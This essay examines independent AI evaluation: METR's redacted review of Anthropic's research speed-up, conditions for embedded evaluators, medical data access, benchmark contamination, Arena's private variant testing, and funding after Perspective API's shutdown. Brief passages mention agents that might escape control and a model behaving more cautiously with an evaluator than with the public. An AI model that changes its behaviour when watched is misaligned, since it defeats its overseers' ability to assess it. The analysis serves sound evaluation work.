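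The second report was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier rate.

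METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

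Readers can still check some of the reasoning and see that "about twice" is one plausible estimate among several. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

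But readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence should have moved METR towards two or some other number. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, but other experts could have debated it, whereas for now they have to rely on METR's judgment.

The access still gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97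 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to two, and no test of the released model could have revealed this.

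Access can also lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

Companies don't always redact evaluations heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies removed almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The pilot was about whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control, whereas the November assessment was about how fast one company was improving and why, which its competitors would like to know. Redaction may therefore be a bigger obstacle to assessing the pace of AI progress than to answering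 other safety questions.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It proposes that trusted evaluators see this material and report their conclusions. That is better than having no outsider see it, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on this arrangement because research on losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods. Readers of a financial audit know which rules the auditor applied, whereas an evaluator of misalignment has to decide what counts as good evidence, and other researchers can't improve on that decision without seeing the evidence.

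### The Forum's five conditions

On September 18, 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators, more than 100 people put their names to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as many people who run evaluation organisations and might get this work. They set five conditions:

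1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board. Redactions should be limited in time and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
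4. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or loss of funding.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The first condition probably excludes Accenture, which has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025. The third lets companies protect critical intellectual property, so Anthropic could argue that its November redactions complied. The second partly makes up for this weakness, because another team with the same access could check METR's conclusion without anyone publishing the evidence.

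The Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which defines terms for credible outside evaluations. The letter cites early adoption by three evaluators: Transluce, METR and SecureBio. A standard helps evaluators refuse bad terms, especially if their competitors refuse too, but it doesn't oblige developers to offer good ones. A frontier developer's public commitment to accept AEF-1 for every evaluation would matter considerably more than adoption by evaluators.

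Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published six days after the letter, focuses on whether evaluators' results are useful rather than whether evaluators get access. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents may achieve no more than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. But he also worries that evaluators who have a desk at the company and join its staff for drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict because closer contact with staff could make evaluators less independent. The Transluce experiment points to another problem, which is that a model may behave more cautiously with an embedded evaluator who appears to be an employee than it does with the public.

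Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state specific safety claims and that the evaluator use its access to try to verify or disprove them. A claim like "our monitors cover every internal agent" can be shown to be false, unlike "we take monitoring seriously." Cotra objects that developers rarely make such precise claims today. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and would have the developer explain any refusal of access and how it will respond to the findings. These rules would make it much easier to notice when an evaluator has had access for months without learning anything important.

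### Patient records

In medicine, evaluators can often buy or borrow the product, but they can't easily get patient records. A university with its own hospital can build several benchmarks from the hospital's records, as Stanford has, while an equally good group without a hospital has to find a partner or use public datasets.

A hospital that already uses a product has both things an evaluator needs, the product's outputs and the patients' outcomes. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without needing to see inside the model. Epic, a leading maker of hospital record software, had developed the tool, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and was much less accurate than Epic had reported.

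Contracts can stop hospitals from publishing such results. Some makers of health record software used to forbid customers to discuss its faults, and Congress restricted this practice in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Rules under the act now stop makers of certified record software from banning most communication about its usability, security or users' experiences. Many separate AI products fall outside that certification, so hospitals that buy them have to negotiate the right to publish.

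Privacy law limits what hospitals can share, but it doesn't forbid evaluation. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, allows a hospital to share records once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, or once an expert has judged the risk of identifying anyone to be very small. Meeting either standard is fairly easy for a table of blood tests and much harder for doctors' notes, which may mention a patient's unusual job or a local accident. European law is generally stricter, because records that someone can still link to a patient usually remain personal data even without a name.

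Commercial chatbots normally run on the developer's computers, so a hospital that tests one on real notes has to send the notes there or find a secure service that will host the model.

There are several ways around these problems:

| Arrangement | What moves | What outsiders have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified copies | Records go to the evaluator | That nobody can identify the patients | Cleaning free text |
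| Private benchmark | The model goes to the hospital | The hospital's answers and scores | Staff to run and maintain it |
| Federated evaluation, as in MedPerf | The model goes to many hospitals | Each hospital's answers | Setup at every site |
| Sealed hardware | Records and model meet in a protected machine | The hardware and cloud companies | Specialised computing and setup |
| Artificial records | No real records move | That invented patients resemble real ones | Creating and checking the records |
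| Public data service | The evaluator goes to the data | The public body that runs it | Fees and waiting for approval |

De-identified copies of hospital records are the best choice for a benchmark that many groups will use, because outsiders can inspect the answers as well as the scores. They are a poor way to find out whether a product works at a particular hospital. To test that, evaluators have to run the model on the hospital's own records where they are held, either at one site or, through federated evaluation, at many. Artificial records are useful for checking software, but they may leave out the unusual cases in which a model fails.

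Most of the expense of testing is in experts' time, legal agreements and technical staff, and computing is rarely the obstacle. Hospitals have to pay these costs even when the results mainly help others. Large teaching hospitals can sometimes afford them, but small rural ones usually can't, so the tests may leave out the patients for whom a product is least reliable.

Only governments can require hospitals to take part. The European Health Data Space, an EU law that came into force in 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to share it for approved purposes, including testing medical AI. Applicants will need a permit from a public body and will generally work with the data in a secure environment instead of taking a copy. Patients will be able to opt out, and the public bodies and data holders may charge fees. Most of these rules don't apply until March 2029.

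Until then, hospitals have the most leverage just before they buy a product. They can make the purchase conditional on the right to test the product on their own patients, repeat the test after each major update, and publish the results without the vendor's consent. A large hospital system can probably insist on these terms by itself, while smaller hospitals would do better to negotiate together.

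## Whether secret test questions stay secret

A hospital that gains the right to test a product every year also has to keep its test questions from the vendor. If the vendor trains on them, next year's score will partly measure how well the model has memorized the questions. Every held-out test set has this problem, and questions can leak in several ways.

### How questions leak

The simplest way for test questions to get into training data is publication, because developers train on nearly all the text they can find. A careful developer can filter out the benchmarks it knows about, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people also copy test questions into new datasets, where a filter may miss them. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice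 test of academic knowledge, and flagged 13.8% as contaminated. They flagged 66.7% of the philosophy questions, but they sampled about nine questions per subject, so this probably means six out of nine.

Contractors are another risk, because the companies that recruit experts to write test questions often sell training data to developers too. Scale AI does both, and runs SEAL, a set of leaderboards with secret questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the tasks in Scale's training data may resemble those in its tests. The resemblance could help Scale's clients on the tests even if nobody leaks a question. A funder may also own the questions, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

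Finally, running the test can expose its questions. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send every question there, and the developer can store it. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose candidates forget most of what they read. The evaluator doesn't send the answers, but a developer could pay experts to work them out, as Romer noted about FrontierMath's held-out problems.

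### Safeguards

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marker strings | A unique string in every record lets developers filter out the test | Copies can lose the string, and filtering is voluntary |
| No-retention contract | The developer promises not to store the questions or train on them | Outsiders can rarely check |
| Sealed computing | The model and the questions meet in hardware that neither side can look into | The developer has to agree, and both sides have to trust the hardware |
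| Fresh questions | The evaluator keeps writing questions newer than the models' training data | They are expensive, and scores from different batches are hard to compare |
| Limited attempts | Each developer may take the test only a few times | One attempt is enough to store the questions |

A contract is the cheapest of these options for a closed model, but it depends on the developer's honesty. Scale AI is stricter and blocks models that may have seen its SEAL questions on an earlier run. This protects the ranking but makes it hard to track one developer's progress on the same questions. Sealed computing replaces the developer's promise with a technical barrier, but so far Google DeepMind has announced only a pilot with a small model.

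Using new questions protects against past leaks, but the new questions can leak too. *LiveMedBench* (Yan and Li, 2026) describes a benchmark that collects new clinical cases every week from online medical communities. Of the 38 models tested, 84% did worse on cases dated after their training data ended. Yan and Li take this as confirmation of widespread contamination risk, but newer cases may also involve treatments or guidelines that weren't in the models' training data. Contamination and outdated knowledge probably both contributed to the drop.

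*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes publishing tests in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. That would remove the need for secrecy if it worked reliably. But a model must read a question to answer it, so anyone who can run the test may also be able to save a readable copy. Cheng (2025), in *Benchmarking Is Broken*, proposes a system that combines several existing safeguards. It would run tests in a sealed environment, draw questions from a bank that evaluators keep renewing, and publish material only after a delay.

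### How to detect a leak

Wu and colleagues showed with their medical benchmark that a gap between a model's scores on seen and unseen questions can reveal a leak. Truong and colleagues cite a test with an obvious gap, in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Most gaps are much smaller, and detecting them takes many more questions.

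Suppose a model gets 80% on 250 questions that its developer has seen and 70% on 50 that it hasn't. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how far it would typically move by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 250 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.070

or 7 points. The 10-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in seven. It proves little. With 200 questions of each kind, the standard error falls to

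√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.043

The same gap is now 2.3 standard errors. A gap that large would happen by chance about one time in fifty, so most researchers would call it significant.

Nearly all the uncertainty in the first case comes from the 50 unseen questions. Even with a million seen questions, the standard error would be about 6.5 points. FrontierMath's held-out set of about 50 problems is therefore too small to rule out a modest advantage.

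The two sets must also be equally hard. The safest method is to write all the questions first and then choose at random which to publish. An evaluator worried that developers' servers may store its questions can split a secret test the same way, keeping back a random batch that it has never sent to anyone. If a later model does much better on the questions already used than on the batch kept back, the used questions have probably leaked.

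### What recent studies found

Most benchmarks have no held-out set, so researchers look for indirect signs that models have memorized the questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from four public medical benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, they also showed the models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%.

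On average, 12 of the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the rest. Some of this gap may be due to difficulty, since easy questions are easier both to answer and to guess from their choices. Even if memory explained the whole gap, it would add less than 2 percentage points to the total score of a model that could reconstruct a quarter of the questions. Hiding the answer choices had a much larger effect, cutting average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. The multiple-choice format therefore seems to be a worse problem for these tests than contamination.

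Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend running the reconstruction test on new questions and rewriting any that several models can reproduce. This is cheap, but an evaluator should run the judging model on its own computers because that model must be given the original question.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) checked exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026 and found limited contamination, which didn't match the drops in models' scores when the researchers altered the questions. A model may do worse on an altered question just because the new version is harder.

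*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested how much exposure to secret test information raises a model's score. Singh created 2,048 families of programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a secret fact that determined the right one. Singh then trained two copies of each of two models, giving each copy the secret facts for a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had been trained on the fact and the other could only guess. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was nearly as large when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the structure stayed the same but the surrounding details changed, so rewording a leaked test doesn't remove the advantage. The gains may be different on real benchmarks, because the training data repeated each record of a secret fact 32 times.

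Outsiders still have trouble proving that a particular frontier model trained on a particular test. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a method that needs only a model's replies. The model predicts a word in a text, first with only the preceding passage and then with similar texts added in front. The added texts usually improve the prediction if the model has never seen the passage, but tend to worsen it if the model has memorised the passage. On 11 open models with known training data, a dataset the model had trained on got a higher contamination score than an unseen one about 95% of the time.

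The method did much worse on frontier models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made the results unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were very likely in their training data scored about the same as texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues conclude that this kind of evidence can't prove on its own that a developer used specific data. An embedded evaluator allowed to search the training data could settle many such cases directly.

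### A referee's objection

Contamination was one of the main objections to Vishwanath and colleagues' comparison of general chatbots with specialised medical tools. In the *Peer Review File*, which *Nature Medicine* published with the article in 2026, one referee pointed out that MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and HealthBench were both public. The first draft included no contamination check or held-out questions, and gave no reason to assume that the newest models hadn't seen the tests. Another referee thought it highly likely that OpenAI had used privileged knowledge of HealthBench in developing its later models, but gave no direct evidence. This referee also said that public benchmarks partly measure how new a model is, which favours general models because their developers update them more often.

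The researchers replied that their 100 questions from NYU Langone were unpublished and had led to the same main result. This was a good answer, but they overstated their case when they wrote that the questions could not have been in any model's training data. The clinicians had originally typed them into the hospital's own privacy-compliant version of GPT, so the claim depends on that service's operator keeping its promises. The researchers then put the questions to six AI systems, some through ordinary websites, so they would be wise to write new ones for the next comparison.

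### The best of many tries

A developer can get an inflated score without seeing any of the questions if it can take a test many times and publish only the best result. The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where members of the public type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to rate each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of that year. Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Separately, the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard turned out to be a version customised to please human voters.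 Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that the rules would change (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Trying many variants raises the expected best score through chance alone. Suppose ten variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a bell curve. The best score falls below some level x only if all ten do, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. This probability is one half when Φ(x) is about 0.933, which puts x 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The expected best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and with 27 variants it is about 2.0. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the best of ten equal variants will therefore look about 15 points better than it is.

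Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome and first-hand experience of the rules.

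In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes arrived. It also objected that the paper's simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. This objection seems fair, particularly because the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

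Fresh votes remove luck, as the operators say. But variants also differ in real ways, and private testing lets a developer find the one Arena's voters like best. That advantage persists as new votes come in, and it may have little to do with whether the model is more useful elsewhere. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response, on social media, didn't address developers publishing their best score and quietly withdrawing the rest.

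Private tests also gave developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers replaced 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show a similar gain on Arena. The result still suggests that developers who get more test questions can train for that style of test.

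Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that gets an early public listing must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. A score based on votes from before a model's release stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw them, and Arena shares conversations from those tests with the developers. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on variants, for example three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but the 2026 rules include neither.

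The same problem can affect a test whose questions never leak. A developer allowed to submit 50 versions of its model to a secret medical benchmark can choose the one that happens to score highest. The evaluator should limit the number of attempts and publish how many each developer made. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would want to know if one got its score on the first try and the other on the fortieth.

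### Secrecy and trust

Keeping test questions secret makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions. Outsiders found gaps in HealthBench because they could read its criteria, but they couldn't look for the errors in FrontierMath's problems, most of which are secret.

Like Esposito and Zhang, Truong and colleagues want evaluators to keep a test's content private and make its design public. They count scoring thresholds as part of the content, and evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to as part of the design. The College Board runs the SAT roughly this way, keeping live questions secret but publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues also draw on economic theory to argue for hiding how much each part of a test counts, since a developer that doesn't know the weights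 has more reason to improve on every part.

They acknowledge the case for full openness, in which anyone can inspect everything and evaluators deal with contamination by adding questions. That may suit research benchmarks, where a slightly inflated score does little harm. For a test that decides whether a hospital buys a product, the compromise seems better, especially if the evaluator publishes old questions once it has replaced them. Outsiders could then check the old questions for mistakes, though too late to prevent decisions based on those mistakes.

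Truong also worked on the Stanford simulation by Dave and colleagues, which complicates this advice. It models six AI developers, their funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of users over 40 simulated months. Language models play some of the organisations and make decisions about budgets and rules. Dave and colleagues compared a world with 13 public benchmarks to one where all 13 were private, and measured the gap between each benchmark's scores and the satisfaction of the users it was most relevant to.

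Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 but widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, because the public and private versions rewarded different things. The clinical benchmark mainly tested knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the simulated developers had worked harder on. Their scores rose although users were no better off. When both versions rewarded exactly the same skills, the consistent pattern disappeared.

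Dave and colleagues built that difference into the simulation, and they present the result as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards. When they started with a different set of benchmarks, the clinical gap never widened in the version of the simulation that used fixed rules instead of language models. The result is therefore weak evidence about any real medical test, but it suggests checking, as a precaution, that the secret questions measure the same skills as the published ones. Assigning questions to the two sets at random would help with this and with detecting leaks.

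### Who can keep a secret

A developer is the worst owner of secret test questions for its own models. Even if it is honest, outsiders cannot confirm that the people who train the models never saw the questions. A data supplier that sells to developers has a milder form of the same conflict of interest, and a consortium has to keep the questions from some of its own members.

Universities are independent enough, but academics like to publish, and students and collaborators see the questions. Universities are better at keeping patient records secret, because privacy law gives them a strong separate reason to do so. This makes a hospital or university medical centre a good owner for a clinical test, as long as it can run the model on its own computers or through a service with strict privacy terms.

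Government perhaps has the best record of keeping test material secret. For years, NIST has tested face recognition software on images that it keeps from the companies, often even after a test is over. It publishes its protocols and detailed results, and Truong and colleagues describe its framework as the gold standard in that field. But companies submit their algorithms to NIST, so the images never have to leave the agency. Developers of closed frontier models rarely hand over their models, and a government institute that tests one on the developer's servers exposes its questions to the developer, just as a university would.

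Secrecy therefore depends at least as much on where the test runs as on who owns the questions. A nonprofit that runs its tests on sealed hardware may keep its questions secret better than a security agency that sends them to a developer that promises to delete them. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities should insist on sealed hardware, because a leaked question about weapons could harm people as well as spoil the test.

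## What happens to a test when its funder leaves

A test whose questions never leak can still end when its funder stops paying for it. Researchers who study online abuse are about to lose their standard measuring tool this way.

Perspective API, made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores short texts for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The service has been free since 2017. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day and rules out direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool has fallen and it wants to work on new challenges. A company is entitled to drop a free product, but much published research depends on this one.

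### Why researchers came to depend on it

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other abuse detectors, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure how people talk online, and 29 to filter toxic text out of training data. The other 18 were critiques.

Perspective launched just as platforms needed automated moderation, in the same year that Germany passed a law requiring them to remove clearly illegal content. It returned results in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw published more documentation than most companies do, and Google's name made the tool look trustworthy. Once popular benchmarks used it, anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it.

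Accuracy had less to do with Perspective's wide use. On tweets by members of Congress, it never scored above 0.33 out of 1 at matching human judgments of incivility. It also did very poorly at detecting hate speech in real-world settings, though academic models did even worse. A free, widely used tool probably makes it harder to raise money for a better one.

### An update nobody announced

RealToxicityPrompts is a set of about 100,000 sentences for testing whether a language model will continue a text offensively. Its makers used Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring tool, to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, then split every sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same sentences in February 2023, more than two years later.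 Because Jigsaw had retrained the tool, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, though these counts give 46%. Only about 5,000 full sentences remained in the most toxic quarter, down from 25,000.

HELM, MedHELM's parent project, used Perspective to score what 37 models wrote in response to these prompts. It kept each model's original score, so its ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved text in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, the scores of 13 models changed, causing 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic answers fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The researchers all worked for Cohere, whose models held the top places before and after, so they had little to gain from the new ranking.

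One proposal is to keep a fixed sample of texts and rescore it whenever a new model joins a ranking. If the sample's scores change, the evaluator should rescore every model. Checking the sample is cheap and would suit any test that relies on someone else's grader. HealthBench has this weakness too, since only OpenAI can keep its original grader available.

The remedy works only while Perspective is running. From January 2027, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score or add a new model to an old ranking on equal terms. Researchers already can't recover earlier versions, because Perspective has no public version numbers.

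Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective and released an archive of scores for 5.9 million snippets of text. Anyone building a replacement can score the same snippets and see where the two tools differ. But the archive records only how Perspective behaved in its final summer, so it can't be used to confirm a result from 2020. Hartmann and colleagues also left out the texts, partly to respect the datasets' licences, and some original posts may no longer be available.

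### What a replacement would need

Hartmann and colleagues set ten requirements for a replacement, five technical and five about governance. The technical ones include a citable version for every release and a clear statement of what the tool measures. No existing toxicity classifier meets both. The most popular open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model, so relying on it would recreate the old dependence.

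They want the replacement to be open source, independent of any company and separate from whatever it evaluates. The separation matters because developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and then to grade the models trained on the rest, so a model could inherit Perspective's mistakes and score well because of them. They also want outsiders to be able to inspect the replacement's own model, its training data and the instructions given to the data's labellers. The communities most affected by abuse should help define toxicity, and the replacement should record their disagreements instead of averaging them. Independent auditors should check it continuously, and its maintainers should publish what they fix.

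The last governance requirement is that the tool should survive the exit of any single funder. If five institutions each pay a fifth of the cost, losing one slows maintenance instead of shutting the tool down. But five funders are harder to find than one, and each may wait for the others, as hospitals perhaps did with the Coalition for Health AI's assurance labs. Hartmann and colleagues concede that no durable funding model exists, and they don't estimate the cost. They want three academic societies to set up a permanent working group with a defined source of money.

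Releasing models openly would protect past research even without steady funding. If Jigsaw had published each version of the model, researchers could have kept running them at their own expense. Future research depends more on funding, because slurs and coded language change and somebody has to keep checking that the tool recognises them.

### Project grants and permanent teams

One company supported Perspective for almost ten years, but many evaluators never have enough money for more than one project. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve projects from late 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions.

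The PAAI framework covers power, access, adequacy and independence. Power concerns who designs a test and who controls the computing, data, money and models it needs. Access concerns the terms on which evaluators get these resources, including for how long. An adequate test is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the AI. Independent evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue their work without anyone's permission.

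African-led teams designed six of the evaluations:

| Project | What it tested | Main resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | Speech recognition in two languages | Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti, South Africa | Recognising sentiment in tweets | University computers, paid cloud services, volunteers | High |
| InkubaLM, South Africa | The team's own small language model | Free Microsoft computing credits | Partial |
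| Uhura, pan-African | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | Free OpenAI credits | Partial |
| AfroBench, pan-African | Models in 64 languages | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench, pan-African | Models in 17 languages | Five short-term sources | Partial |

Two others were medical studies led from Spain and the United States, and two were reviews that ran no models, including a Kenyan critique of HealthBench. The remaining two were international exercises involving Kenya's AI safety institute. In the later one, the institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform.

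Short-term money paid for some good evaluations. AfroBench covered more African languages than any earlier benchmark. Sunbird needed only about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, and the Spanish study, which tested software on ultrasound scans from five African countries, ran on a single consumer graphics card. But all twelve projects relied on resources that would run out. None documents all three of a permanent team, dedicated computing and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's institute comes closest, with public records of the team and the mandate but not the computing.

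Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, so they may have missed arrangements that nobody has written about. Their sample has no permanently funded evaluator for comparison. They acknowledge that few academic evaluations anywhere would meet all the minimum conditions in the AEF-1 standard, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to Africa.

The ratings also describe a project's independence better than its chances of survival. Sunbird is rated highly independent partly because a donor can't withdraw a grant at will, whereas a company can withdraw credits. With either kind of support, the team has to find new money when the term ends.

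### Ways to pay for upkeep

| Source | How long it lasts | What could end it | Who may gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Usually a few years | The funder doesn't renew | The funder, over topics |
| Membership fees | Year to year | Members leave | The members who pay most |
| Endowment | Indefinitely, if returns keep up with costs | Bad investments or rising costs | The trustees |
| Government budget line | Year to year, sometimes for decades | Cuts or a change of government | Ministers and officials |
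| Paid services | As long as customers need them | A free rival or falling demand | The customers |

Grants can support a test for a long time if the funder keeps renewing them. CASP is a contest held every two years in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins and other molecules before the measured structures become public. NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists a project period of June 2012 to May 2025 and an award of $638,990 for fiscal year 2024. CASP (2026) reports that the contest's seventeenth round went ahead after that period ended. The contest's website still names an NIH institute as sponsor, so support may have continued under another award. CASP gets its test material from laboratories that are about to publish new structures. A medical benchmark that has to pay physicians for every question would be harder to sustain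 on the same budget.

Membership fees suit a test that many companies want. At MLCommons' top rate of $90,000, covering upkeep of $2 million a year would take 23 large companies. They could all leave at once if the industry had a bad year or the test became embarrassing.

An endowment gives more security but costs far more to set up. Suppose upkeep is $2 million a year and the trustees draw 4% of the fund annually. The fund must then hold

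$2 million / 0.04 = $50 million

The 4% draw is sustainable if, for example, investments return 6% a year and costs rise by 2%. More generally, if r is the yearly return and g the yearly growth in costs, the fund needs

$2 million / (r − g)

If costs rose by 4% a year instead, perhaps because harder questions need scarcer experts, the same test would need $100 million. Drawing 4% a year from everything the AI Safety Fund has received would yield only about $400,000 annually.

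Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to justify a permanent fund. A fund designed to run out after ten years would need only about $16 million, under the original assumptions of 6% returns and 2% cost growth. A permanent endowment makes more sense for an institute that keeps replacing its tests.

A government can pay $2 million a year without first raising $50 million, and a regular budget line can support permanent staff. But public money often comes as a project grant, like TEF-Health's, which ends in December 2027.

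Paid services might have kept Perspective going. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. At that volume, charging about 1.1 cents per thousand requests would raise $2 million a year. Perspective may have cost much more than that to run, and many users would have left once they had to pay. But fees from publishers that moderate comments could have subsidised free access for researchers. Relying on those publishers would also have carried little risk of a conflict of interest, because most of them weren't the developers whose models Perspective graded. An evaluator of frontier models has far fewer customers, and most of them are the companies it tests.

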